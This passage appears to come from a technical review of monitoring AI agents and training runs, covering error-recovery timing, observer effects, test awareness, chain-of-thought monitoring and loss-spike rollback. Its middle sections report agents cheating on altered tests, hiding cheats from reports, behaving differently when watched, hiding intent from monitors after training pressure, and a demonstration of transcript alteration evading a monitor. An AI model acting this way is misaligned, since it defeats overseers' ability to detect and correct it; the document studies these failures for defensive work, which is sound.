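The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although the slowest took 78 steps on desktop and 48 on web. Agents are less likely to recover from an error that lasts beyond those first few steps. On desktop tasks, they eventually recovered from 55% of errors, and at least half of those recoveries took no more than two steps. So after two steps, agents have recovered from at least 27% of all errors and will recover from at most 38% of the rest. On web tasks, the chance of recovery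 falls from 33% at the start to at most 20% after three steps.

Waiting two steps therefore avoids at least 27 interventions for every 100 desktop errors and adds at most 200 steps of delay. If a correction would work equally well two steps later, waiting is worthwhile when avoiding an intervention is worth more than about seven steps of work. It isn't worthwhile if one of those two steps might send a payment or delete a file.

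Agents may also learn from correcting themselves, although the evidence is weak. Duan and colleagues paired each corrected error with every later error in the same run. Agents corrected the later error in 76.0% of same-type pairs and 47.5% of different-type pairs. But this gap could arise without learning, because some types of error are easier to fix, and an agent that has fixed one of those will probably fix the next as well. Runs with many errors also supply many pairs, so they count for more in these percentages.

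Runs in which the agent corrected every error succeeded 60.0% of the time, compared with 20.6% when it corrected none and 18.0% when it corrected only some. One uncorrected error can ruin a task, which may be why partial recovery showed no advantage. Easier tasks could make both recovery and success more likely, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of recovery itself.

ReInBench shows what happened when agents continued without help after an error. Duan and colleagues tested no interventions, so the data can't show whether help would have fixed the same errors faster or saved the runs that failed. They also judged recovery only up to the end of each record, so an agent that ran out of steps just after an error counts as not having recovered.

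### Predicting which errors will last

An operator who could predict which errors would last would not need to wait. ReCoF, a predictor from the same study, uses the task and up to five recent steps, the last of which is the error. Several classifiers trained on past recoveries take the text and screenshots as input, and a language model separately predicts whether the agent will recover. A final classifier combines these outputs, and the weight it gives each trained classifier depends on the language model's prediction.

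The published rates for the 238 desktop errors in the test imply that ReCoF flagged about 65 of the 94 that lasted and about 30 of the 144 that the agents later fixed. Overall, it was right about 75% of the time, compared with 71% for asking a language model directly and 61% for assuming that the agents would fix every error. ReCoF caught 75% of lasting errors for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 59% for Kimi K2.5.

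Live use would be harder, because Duan and colleagues gave ReCoF the location of the error, which a real monitor would first have to find. Even when a monitor predicts that an error will last, intervening may not help, as Zhang and colleagues found when they compared handing a task over with giving up.

### A threshold trigger that stayed on

Some monitors are designed to trigger an intervention when signs of trouble accumulate. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) replayed five runs of coding agents through a monitor that scores 18 simulated emotions, as if the agent were a human developer. One trigger fired whenever frustration was at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. In every run, the score passed 0.7 between actions 12 and 21 and stayed above it until the end. The trigger fired on 39% to 80% of all actions, so it couldn't be used to choose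 a specific moment to intervene.

Modgil first attributed this to the agents building up frustration faster than it faded, but withdrew that explanation in the second version of the paper. The fading mechanism never ran in the replays, and none of the monitor's eight rules could lower a score. The score therefore could not fall when the agents used language typical of recovery, as they did on 21 of 218 steps. It stayed high because of how the monitor worked, so it is not evidence that the agents failed to recover.

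A monitor's alarm can stay on even when its score decays as intended. If the score gains *g* per step on average and loses a share *d* of its value each step, it levels off at *g*/*d*, where gain and loss are equal. With *g* = 0.05 and *d* = 0.1, it settles around 0.5, so an alarm set at 0.7 rarely goes off. With *d* = 0.05, it settles around 1.0 and the alarm stays on. With no decay, the score rises to the top of the scale. CUSUM avoids this while the system is working properly because ordinary readings lower its total.

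Modgil also asked language models to decide, for each action in one 56-action run, whether someone should pause the agent, ask it to reflect or ask it to clarify. GPT-5.4-mini never recommended any of these. The larger GPT-5.4 recommended few interventions when it saw only the agent's last three thoughts. When it saw the whole run so far, it recommended reflection on 32% of actions. A Claude model recommended interventions under both conditions.

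None of the judges matched the main human annotator well. Claude scored best in the main results, where it recommended reflection 13 times and matched two of the annotator's five choices. Thirteen random choices would match about 1.2 of them. An earlier run of Claude with the same settings recommended reflection six times and scored more than twice as high, so a single run is weak evidence of a judge's skill.

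### Disagreement about the right moment

Three trained annotators reviewed the same 56 actions using identical written instructions and flagged 8, 6 and 15 of them. Two annotators flagged the same action in six cases, and all three never did. Random flagging at the same rates would produce between four and five matches between pairs of annotators.

Krippendorff's *α* measures the annotators' agreement as 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For whether an action needed any intervention, *α* was 1 − 0.2738/0.2874, or 0.047. The annotators also disagreed about the type of help. *α* was 0.226 for reflection and below 0 for clarification, and one annotator never chose a pause.

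This is a single run with few flags, so it can't show how much people disagree in general. One annotator also flagged 53 of the 56 actions at first and had to start again after clearer instructions. But the result still casts doubt on a monitor's score that is based on one person's judgment of when to intervene, because a monitor that agrees with one annotator may disagree with another. Comparing the monitor with either annotator also doesn't show whether intervening would have helped. In this run the agent eventually fixed the bug alone, so none of the flagged interventions was necessary for success, although some might have saved time.

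People may disagree about when to intervene because several moments work equally well, so disagreement doesn't mean that timing is unimportant. A claim that one moment is better than another therefore needs evidence from outcomes. ReInBench's reviewers answered a more factual question, whether an error's effect had gone. They settled disagreements by discussion, and the paper doesn't report how often they agreed beforehand.

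### Position in the task and time since the error

The studies start their clocks at different points and test different responses:

| Study | What "early" refers to | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vasudev and colleagues | The first two steps of the task | Undo an action or add a warning |
| Wang and colleagues | The first part of a chain of reasoning | Continue again; in DynaSteer, edit internal states |
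| Xie and colleagues | Before other agents read a false claim | Block the claim and return it |
| Duan and colleagues | The first few steps after an error | None |

If an error begins at step 40 and triggers an alarm at step 41, the alarm comes late in the task but the error is only one step old. Little work depends on it yet, so it may be easy to correct. When an alarm sounds at step 2, there may be no error to correct. Vasudev and colleagues advise against intervening in the first two steps, based on runs that would have succeeded if left alone. Their advice is a reason to distrust early predictions of failure, but not to ignore a confirmed error at step 2.

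The kind of error also affects how long an operator can wait. In the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the decisive error was typically one step away from the point after which the agent never recovered. Agents often fixed the many minor errors in ReInBench within two or three steps. A short wait therefore suits errors in general but may be too long for the few that decide the outcome. ReCoF can only partly separate lasting errors from temporary ones.

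Editing internal states also differs from sending a warning, which adds text that the agent has to deal with and can prompt a needless search. DynaSteer replaces one sentence without adding a warning. It intervenes only where the model is uncertain and adjusts the strength of the edit to the model's current state. Interrupting Qwen-3-8B lowered its success on HotPotQA in the tests by Vasudev and colleagues, whereas DynaSteer raised the model's score on that benchmark from 37.4% to 55.4%.

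The model's unaided score was much higher in the tests with interruptions, so the two set-ups differed and the comparison is only suggestive. Early timing can't explain most of DynaSteer's gain, because ACT, an older editing method without the early cut-off, reached 54.6%. Editing also requires access to the model's internal activations, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have. Regenerating a sentence of reasoning can't undo an action an agent has already taken.

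In a team, the operator can hold back an agent's messages while the agent tries to correct itself. With the fitted values for a coordinator and four workers, a false claim would reach about 91% of the team if the operator waited two rounds without holding any messages. If the coordinator keeps working but its messages are held for a check, it has the same two rounds to recover and the workers don't build on the error. The workers may have nothing to do in the meantime, so holding messages is most useful when a false claim would do more harm than the delay.

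## Experiments: how monitoring changes the system it watches

A monitor can change a system just by reading it, and responses to its alarms can change the data that people later use to judge the monitor. This observer effect has five channels, which depend on different things, so a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. The experiments on early and late action treat a monitor as having no effect until someone acts on its alarm.

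| Channel | What makes it stronger | Remedy | Main cost of the remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Load and delay | More frequent or larger checks | Sampling | Later detection and missed brief faults |
| Belief in being watched | What the system knows or can infer about the monitor | Silent logging | No deterrence |
| Training pressure | Use of the monitor's signal in training | Keeping the monitor out of training | Loss of a training signal |
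| Approval requests | More frequent requests | Asking only about risky actions | Other actions go ahead without review |
| Changed data | Acting on more alarms, and acting effectively | Withholding action at random | Failures that action would have prevented |

### Load and delay

In *The Observer Effect*, a Kode Vicious advice column, a programmer described a new monitoring system that had overloaded several of the company's servers by polling them for data too often. The company solved the problem by polling only every ten minutes.

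Kode Vicious timed one such request on a server. Reading more than 9,000 settings took 0.26 seconds of processor time. Making that request once a minute would use 0.4% of one processor core, but making it once a second would use 26%.

The slowdown can be much larger than the added load. In the simplest model of a queue, with requests arriving at random, the average response time is *S*/(1 − *u*), where *S* is the time a request takes on an idle server and *u* is the share of time the server is busy. If monitoring raises *u* from 50% to 55%, responses take 11% longer. If it raises *u* from 90% to 95%, they take twice as long. Extra polling therefore does most harm when a server is already busy, which is also when an operator most wants more data. The polling's own load also shows up in the readings and may hide the original problem.

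Monitoring an AI model can add far more overhead, because the monitor is often a model too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored (the compute used to run a model to produce output), though this varies substantially between workloads. With a fixed amount of compute, a 20% overhead leaves room for about 83% (1/1.2) of the original runs.

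This is the company's own estimate, and it doesn't show how much longer each run takes. A monitor on separate machines may cause no delay if the agent doesn't wait for it. When Xiao and colleagues made an agent wait for every check, safe household tasks took 45% longer.

OpenAI limits the compute used for monitoring by working in stages. Small classifiers read the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more compute. As an illustration, suppose the classifiers add 2% to the compute, and an investigation uses three times as much compute as the run it examines. If 6% of runs lead to an investigation, the total overhead is 2% + 6% × 3 = 20%. Halving the number of investigations would reduce it to 11%. False alarms from a monitor that uses little compute can therefore account for most of the overhead.

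Sampling reduces the load by reading only some of the steps. Its effect on detection depends on how long the evidence lasts. If a fault permanently changes an agent's behaviour and CUSUM needs 14 readings to detect it, reading every tenth step increases the delay to about 140 steps. If the only evidence is a single command, a monitor that reads every tenth step misses it 90% of the time. One check at the end can be enough to catch a fault that stays in the finished code, provided that the fault does no harm before then.

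### Steering test awareness

People sometimes behave differently when they know someone is watching, which psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. A language model's output may also change when its input suggests an observer. Being tested is a different cue from being watched, because a test may suggest that the model's actions have no real consequences, while a reviewer suggests that someone will judge those actions.

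Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, manipulated the first cue inside three open models with 32 billion parameters each. By "test awareness" they mean only that a model's reasoning mentions being tested. Their method had four steps:

1. They wrote 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. One version of each named a plausible website or organisation, and the other an obviously fictitious one.
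2. A language model marked passages where the reasoning mentioned a test and passages where it dealt only with the task.
3. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two kinds of passage from the model's internal activations. It was right 93% to 95% of the time.
4. They edited the model's weights along the direction the classifier had found, to make such reasoning more or less common.

The edits worked as intended. In QwQ, one of the models, the share of responses that mentioned a test rose from 17.7% to 57.9% with one edit and fell to 0.8% with the opposite one.

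Abdelnabi and Salem then gave the models 150 pairs of harmful tasks that required a tool call, such as forging a transcript from Stanford University or from "Test University". The table shows how often each model carried out the task:

| Model | Target | Unedited | Less test awareness | More test awareness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ | Real | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| | Fictitious | 69.7% | 53.0% | 85.2% |
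| Qwen3 | Real | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| | Fictitious | 37.5% | 68.0% | 42.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | Real | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |
| | Fictitious | 20.8% | 15.4% | 40.2% |

More test awareness made all three models more willing to do harm, although the change for Qwen3 was small. Less test awareness reduced harmful actions in QwQ but roughly doubled them in Qwen3. An evaluator therefore can't correct a test result by assuming that models always behave better when they recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) also argues that evaluations in general can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is in use.

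The edits may also have changed the results through side effects. Those meant to reduce test awareness could be up to five times as strong as those meant to increase it, so Qwen3 may have lost some of its tendency to refuse. Abdelnabi and Salem also found no significant change in harmful compliance on two other sets of requests, where a language model judged the answers.

Finding a signal for test awareness inside a model doesn't prove that the signal controls the model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found such signals in 35 open models, but adding the corresponding direction at a single layer in three of them barely changed their behaviour.

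### Telling a model that someone is watching

In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) ran 100 debates on whether AI is conscious. In each, four agents based on GPT-5.2 debated for ten rounds after receiving one of five notices. The study mainly measured the ratio of different words to total words, and how much this ratio rose between the first and last rounds.

| Notice to the agents | Rise in word variety | Average message length |
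| --- | --- | --- |
| University researchers are observing and evaluating | 24.9% | 1,205 characters |
| The session is under observation and evaluation | 24.2% | 1,208 |
| An AI system is observing and evaluating | 22.2% | 1,201 |
| Nobody is observing | 20.6% | 1,198 |
| Researchers are the audience but aren't evaluating | 17.7% | 1,239 |

After correction for multiple comparisons, word variety differed significantly only between the conditions with evaluating researchers and a passive audience, by 7.2 points (1.05 standard deviations). The 4.3-point gap (about 0.65 standard deviations) between evaluating researchers and no observer could be due to chance. Messages for the passive audience were also about 3% longer than the others. The notices therefore affected style, but the study provides only weak evidence that observation itself was the cause. The agents discussed the same philosophical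 positions at a similar depth in all conditions.

Covas and Hidalgo Toledo argue that AI auditors affect a model less than human auditors do, but that difference wasn't significant either. They also report a replication in which three of the four condition means match the original ones to one decimal place, although each mean has a standard error of more than one point. Independent runs would rarely agree so closely, so the replication adds less support than it seems to.

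Every condition in the experiment included a notice about observers. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) points out that telling someone nobody is watching is different from saying nothing about observers. The notice "Nobody is observing" may itself have affected the debates, so that condition doesn't show how the agents would normally write.

There is stronger evidence of an effect on cheating. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, gave coding agents programming problems with one altered test, so that no correct solution could pass. An agent could pass only by cheating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did this on 22 of 60 problems, by writing code that treated the altered case as an exception. Ghosh then added one sentence to the instructions and repeated the same problems:

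| Added sentence | Problems with cheating, out of 60 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript to check for cheating | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| Do not write special cases for the tests | 1 |

With the notice about an AI reviewer, Sonnet stopped cheating on 15 problems and started cheating on one, which would be very unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.0005). It still solved 29 of 30 ordinary problems. Ghosh hadn't preregistered this comparison as a hypothesis, but had chosen the statistical test before looking at the results.

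Part of the effect may come from the agent learning the rule. A notice about checks for cheating also implies that cheating is unwelcome, and a plain rule without an observer worked at least as well. But the notice "This session is recorded" mentions no rule and still reduced cheating by almost three quarters, so mentioning a record seems to matter too. The human reviewer and the AI reviewer had similar effects.

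Ghosh also tested whether cheating would move to a command line falsely described as unrecorded. None of the four remaining cheats moved there, but with only four cases, that would happen about 6% of the time even if half of all cheats normally moved.

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) found almost no effect from a similar notice. Mehta put misleading hints into multiple-choice questions for 11 models and counted how often the models' reasoning mentioned the hint. Telling the models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning raised the rate from 20.7% to 21.8%, which could be chance. The most effective of several other wordings added 6.3 points.

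The two results are compatible because Ghosh measured a clearly improper act, while Mehta measured whether a model mentioned something in the question it was given. A notice can discourage cheating without making a model's reasoning more complete.

Asking directly worked much better in both studies. When Mehta asked a follow-up question about hints, the models confirmed noticing them 99.4% of the time. That question was leading, but Ghosh asked only for a final report on what the agent had changed and why, and all 55 cheats in the main study appeared in the reports. Without that request, Sonnet and the larger Opus 5.5 had mentioned none of their 52 cheats.

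Asking a model for disclosure can also backfire. When Mehta told models to look for hints before answering, every response counted as mentioning one, but so did 68.2% of responses to questions without hints. Accuracy fell by 15.9 points. Mehta scored responses by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice", so a response that correctly reported no hint could also count. Asking the model after it finishes avoids distracting it during the task.

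### Logging without a notice

An operator can avoid announcing the monitor by keeping a silent log. In Ghosh's experiments, a program outside the agent's reach recorded every tool call and signed the record to make later changes detectable. In a scripted demonstration, altering the agent's own transcript hid two calls from a simple monitor, but the signed record still contained them. This shows a weakness that an agent could exploit, though Sonnet never altered its transcript in a 40-run pilot.

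Silent logging does not deter misconduct the way a notice can. In Ghosh's tests, this could mean 22 cases of cheating instead of 8. But an operator who measured cheating only with the notice and then removed it would expect a rate of 13% and might get 37%. A clear rule can prevent misconduct without drawing attention to the monitor, as long as the operator knows which misconduct to forbid. To measure the observer effect, an operator can include the notice in a random half of runs and silently log all of them.

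A model may infer that it is being tested even if it isn't told. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, argues that this may be unavoidable for some high-stakes tasks, because developers probably don't yet use models for them. A model could therefore reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

Adding a reassuring sentence doesn't reliably solve this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model trained to produce a particular marker during evaluations. Telling the model that it was not being evaluated almost eliminated the marker, but saying that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, since a deployed model can still be evaluated.

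Evaluators already face this problem with leading models. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has affected the results of alignment evaluations, which examine whether models behave as intended. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess one frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would not be reliable.

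Only one of 570 transcripts in Ghosh's baseline runs contained a remark that the task looked like a test. This is weak evidence that the models didn't recognize it as one, because the transcripts didn't include their hidden reasoning, and Sonnet and Opus wrote little visible text.

### Training on what the monitor reads

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text can reveal a plan to cheat before the result does. *CoT Monitoring* (2025), an OpenAI study, found that a monitor that could read an agent's reasoning detected cheating on coding tasks much better than one that saw only actions and outputs. Ghosh cites earlier research in which access to reasoning raised the detection rate for two widespread kinds of cheating from 60% to 95%.

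Training a model on a monitor's signal can make that signal less informative. Suppose passing a test earns a reward of 1, an honest failure earns 0, and there is a penalty of 1 if the model's reasoning mentions a plan to cheat. A model that passes by cheating then earns 0 if its reasoning mentions the plan and 1 if it doesn't. Unless something else detects the cheating, training favours silent cheating over both open cheating and honest failure. Ghosh reports that in earlier experiments, too much optimisation against a monitor taught a model to hide its intention while continuing to cheat.

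This effect occurs only if what the monitor finds affects the model's weights, however much reasoning it reads. But even a small influence on the reward can matter if training is long. Suppose only 1% of cheating is silent at first, and each update multiplies the ratio of silent to open cheating by 1.01. The two become equally common after ln(99)/ln(1.01), or about 460, updates. If each update increases the ratio by only a thousandth as much, it takes about 460,000.

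OpenAI may have accidentally put such pressure on its own models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that reviewed a draft of OpenAI's report, writes in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that some models that scored training runs could read the chain of thought of the model in training. The affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found the problem with a new automated system that scans past training for such errors.

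OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably hadn't made the models much harder to monitor. It presented two kinds of evidence:

- Giving the graders access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on their scores.
- A measure of how well monitors could read the models stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and found no effect on this measure.

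Redwood Research mostly agreed, and estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern raised by the discovery. The remaining concern is that a rare but important kind of statement might have disappeared. For example, a model might have mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader might have given only those a lower score. That would be about 15 in every million trajectories overall, so few that the comparison of scores could miss the difference. The model could then have learned to leave out those statements while the general measure stayed the same.

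Redwood Research estimated about a 3% chance that the training had suppressed mentions of harmful goals or similar warning signs. If the model attempted a harmful action, its reasoning would probably still reveal it, but researchers might have lost earlier evidence of a harmful goal.

The scale of modern training makes this hard to rule out. Redwood Research estimated that the training might have involved ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of those tokens were affected and access to the reasoning changed 1% of the affected scores, about 1.5 billion tokens contributed to the pressure. OpenAI had run experiments that deliberately put pressure on reasoning, and all but one used more affected samples than the training of any released model. The properties tested didn't change substantially. Redwood Research accepted this as strong evidence about those properties, but noted that others, such as rare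 mentions of harmful goals, might change faster.

Other developers have made the same mistake. Redwood Research reports that three Anthropic models had their reasoning exposed to graders in 8% of training episodes. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this problem. OpenAI's later discovery of its own mistake shows that outsiders can't reliably tell from a model's seemingly frank reasoning whether graders have ever seen it.

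Even if a monitor's scores are left out of the reward, the monitor still influences what a model learns if the developer discards every run it flags and trains on the rest. Keeping the monitor out of training entirely avoids this, but developers then can't train directly against the faults their best monitor finds. They can fix the tests that allowed cheating or use a separate monitor for training, though the model may learn to evade that monitor in ways that also work against the one kept out.

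Separation also doesn't guarantee informative reasoning. Redwood Research notes that rewards for the final output can affect the chain of thought, and that a new model can inherit uninformative reasoning from an older model's outputs. Golechha, Black and Bloom, researchers at the AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat. The reasoning became misleading in the run with a KL penalty, a common training term that keeps a model close to its original behaviour, but stayed consistent with the cheating in the run without it. Two runs can't establish the cause, but they suggest that a monitor can lose information even if no grader reads the reasoning.

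### Requests for human approval

An approval request pauses the agent until a person answers. If the person approves and the software keeps the exchange out of the agent's conversation, the agent continues with the same information as before. The interruption then delays the agent but shouldn't otherwise affect it, unless a file, price or deadline changed while it waited. A refusal is different because the agent has to find another way to proceed. The harm that random rollbacks caused in the experiments by Vasudev and colleagues therefore doesn't show how much harm approvals do.

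The delay grows with the number of requests. An agent that needs 60 steps of ten seconds each finishes in ten minutes without approvals. If a person approves every step and takes 15 seconds each time, the task takes 25 minutes. With approval at every tenth step, it takes 11.5 minutes. These times assume that the person stays at the screen. One request that waits 20 minutes for someone to return causes more delay than 60 quick ones.

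Frequent requests may also make the reviewer less effective, as Anthropic's test of Claude Code suggested. Suppose a session has 200 actions, one of which is dangerous and equally likely to come at any point. If the reviewer's chance of blocking it drops from 17% to 5% after the 50th prompt, roughly as in that test, reviewing every action gives an 8% chance of stopping the dangerous one.

Suppose a program selects 50 actions for review. The reviewer stays in the early part of the session, when they have a 17% chance of stopping a dangerous action they see. The program then needs to select the dangerous action only 47% of the time to match full review, with a quarter of the requests. This is a simplified calculation, not a measured result, and an 8% chance of stopping the action is poor protection either way. For an action that could cause serious harm, a reliable automatic block or a reviewer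 with better evidence would help more than another prompt.

### When successful interventions look like false alarms

Suppose a monitor raises 100 alarms, and 60 of them concern runs that would fail without intervention. The operator acts on every alarm and prevents 48 of these failures, so only 12 runs fail. If the operator counts an alarm as correct only when a failure follows, the monitor seems right 12% of the time instead of 60%. Turning off the monitor because of this result would bring back the 48 failures.

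If *p* is the share of alarms that are true, *r* the recovery rate and *d* the disruption rate, the share that appears correct is

*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*d*

With *p* = 60%, *r* = 80% and *d* = 0, this gives the 12% in the example. If the intervention also causes eight of the 40 sound runs (20%) to fail, the monitor's apparent accuracy rises to 20% only because the operator did harm. If the operator shuts down every flagged run and counts each shutdown as a failure, all 100 alarms appear correct.

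This distortion depends on how many alarms lead to action and how much that action changes outcomes. It can occur even if the system has no information about the monitor. More frequent checks make it worse only if they lead to more interventions.

Hospitals face the same problem with programs that predict which patients will soon need to return. If a doctor arranges a follow-up appointment for a high-risk patient and the patient stays well, the prediction appears wrong. In *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) used simulations to compare ways of detecting when such a program gets worse. A method that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect the change when predictions got worse for all patients, partly because the program's apparent accuracy had already fallen when doctors started using it. In other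 cases, the method was among the slowest.

Withholding action on a random sample of alarms shows what would have happened without it. If the operator in the example leaves 20 of the 100 alarms alone, about 12 of those runs should fail, which gives an unbiased estimate of 60% for the failure rate without action. But with a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval is about 39% to 78%. Narrowing it to about 10 points either way requires about 92 untreated alarms. At the rates in the example, action would have prevented about 10 of the failures among 20 untreated alarms, and about 44 among 92.

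Randomising treatment doesn't always speed up detection. In simulations by Feng and colleagues, it helped when predictions became worse for patients with a follow-up appointment, because it put more patients in that group. It slowed detection when predictions became worse for patients without an appointment, because doctors would otherwise have left most patients in that group.

A monitor can partly avoid this drawback by predicting two risks for each case, one with the intervention and one without. The operator compares each outcome with the prediction for the action taken. Among the methods that Feng and colleagues adjusted for treatment, checking whether such predictions were overconfident detected problems most reliably, and randomisation made little difference to how quickly it did so. Without randomisation, though, the method assumes that the records contain everything that influenced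 both the treatment and the outcome. If an operator intervenes in the worst cases because of something the records don't include, the intervention may look less effective than it is.

When an operator can reset a task, they can let a copy of the run continue without the intervention in an isolated environment. This takes computing time but allows no additional failures in real use. It also works for dangerous actions, if the isolation holds and the copy behaves as the original would have. When an isolated copy isn't possible and the harm could be irreversible, the operator can randomise between two protective responses, such as a pause and a shutdown. This shows which response works better, but not how many alarms were true.

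## Records of training runs: rollback, checkpoints and early signs

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict text over hundreds of thousands of updates. Operators mainly watch the loss, the model's average prediction error on the latest batch of text. It should fall slowly, and a sudden rise is called a loss spike.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, shows how much loss spikes differ. While the team was training its largest model, with 375 billion parameters, the loss once jumped from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step and then carried on as before. Another spike began at step 84,114. The loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4, stayed above 2 for 151 steps and still hadn't fully recovered at step 84,547. The team went back to step 82,001 and trained again from there without a spike.

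That rollback discarded about 2,550 steps, or 1.2% of the 210,000 steps in that phase of training. Only 433 of them came after the spike began. A faster alarm would not have saved the rest, because training returned to a point well before the spike.

### Why some spikes pass and others end in divergence

Each update moves the model's weights in the downhill direction on the loss. Near the floor of a valley, each update multiplies the weights' distance from the floor by 1 − *ηK*, where *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the update, and *K* is the curvature of the valley. If *ηK* is above 2, the weights overshoot the floor and land higher on the opposite wall each time.

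*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a model with two weights and the loss (*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)²/2 to show that the loss can rise early both in a run that recovers and in one that diverges. The loss is zero along a valley floor where *w*₁*w*₂ = 1, and the curvature across the valley, *w*₁² + *w*₂², varies along it. With a learning rate of *η* = 0.5, updates are unstable wherever the curvature is above 4. If training starts just off the floor, at *w*₁*w*₂ = 1.01, where the curvature is 5, the loss climbs from 0.00005 to 0.40 in 13 updates. The growing swings then carry the weights to a flatter part of the valley, with a curvature of about 3, and the loss falls back almost to zero. If training starts where the curvature is 9, the loss grows without limit.

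It is still unknown whether spikes in large models work this way. Another explanation involves Adam, a common training algorithm that scales each update by a running average of recent squared gradients (the gradient is the slope of the loss). *COPUS* (2026) describes spikes that occur when the batch size and learning rate increase together. Adam's average still reflects the old gradients, so the updates are too large for a few steps. Once the average reflects the new gradients, the spike ends without intervention.

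Other faults develop unnoticed for most of a run. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) trained two models of 404 million parameters at different learning rates. The models' losses were nearly identical until late in training, when the loss of the model with the higher rate stopped falling and rose steadily.

The problem was in the last layer, which gives every possible next word a score. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same amount to all of them is harmless in exact arithmetic. But training often uses bfloat16, a number format with only two to three significant digits. Between 128 and 256 it can store only whole numbers, so scores of 200.1 and 200.3 both become 200. In tests on smaller models, lower precision in this layer made the divergence happen earlier, while 32-bit precision kept training stable.

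### Rollback and skipped batches

The training loss of Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, spiked roughly 20 times. According to *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023), Google's team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike did not return. The skipped batches caused no spike when the team later fed them to the model, so the cause was the combination of those batches with the model's state at that moment.

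Skipping data may only postpone the problem. When training small models, Chen and colleagues skipped the batches that triggered spikes and restored the optimizer's earlier state, but more spikes followed. Many spikes need no response. In Meta's training run for a 546-billion-parameter model, Molybog and colleagues found that the loss recovered from most spikes within about a dozen steps.

Newer systems therefore treat brief and long spikes differently. According to *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the report on a model called Ling, brief spikes have little effect, but long ones can reduce benchmark scores almost to chance. When Ling's training system detects a spike, it skips the update and puts the data in a later batch. If the spike continues, it also lowers the learning rate. Skipping updates wastes far less computation than a rollback because it discards them one at a time.

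The monitor for the largest *K2-Horizon* model read the loss every 30 minutes. It restarted the run from a checkpoint if the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten consecutive steps and exceeded 1.2 at least once. Fixed limits like these need adjusting when the data changes. The second phase of training used a new mix of data, and the loss averaged 1.10 at first and 0.98 at the end, so healthy training would have met the first condition almost all the time.

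The team usually resumed from the latest checkpoint, at most 250 steps back. In 40 cases it went back further, once by 4,217 steps, or 2% of that phase. Restarting from the latest checkpoint can fail repeatedly if that checkpoint already contains the fault. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. The run resumed from step 199,500 ten times, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked again within a few steps. Rolling back to step 196,000 got the run past this point, but the loss spiked again later. Near step 200,520, the run returned to step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 solved the problem.

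If each of those forty attempts lasted about 20 steps, they wasted roughly 800 steps, plus the time for forty relaunches. Going straight back to step 200,000 would have meant repeating only 500 more steps than one shallow restart. The team had deliberately set no limit on repeated restarts, so that a series of them would alert an engineer to a bad checkpoint. A deeper rollback after the first few failures would probably have wasted fewer steps and less time.

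### Precursors and prevention

The gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the gradient, gave little warning of spikes in the *K2-Horizon* run. In the first phase, the odds of a spike were multiplied by 1.9 for each standard deviation that the logarithm of the gradient norm was above normal during the previous ten steps. Earlier rises had no measurable effect. That phase had 267 spikes in at least 210,000 steps, so the chance of a spike starting at any given step was about 0.13%. Even with the logarithm two standard deviations above normal, the chance would have been below 0.5%. The rise may also be the first part of the spike itself.

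The size of the weight updates may be a more reliable sign. In *Marin 32B Spike Fixing*, a training log for another open model, the team reports that spikes in update size always came before loss spikes. But limiting the updates made little difference, so a quantity that gives early warning of a fault may not be a useful place to intervene. The run later had a spike from which the loss did not fully recover.

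Signals that build up slowly leave more time to act. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, rounding error in the last layer grew by orders of magnitude before each late divergence. The scores grew too, but they also grew in the 32-bit runs that stayed stable, so monitoring the scores alone would have led to false alarms.

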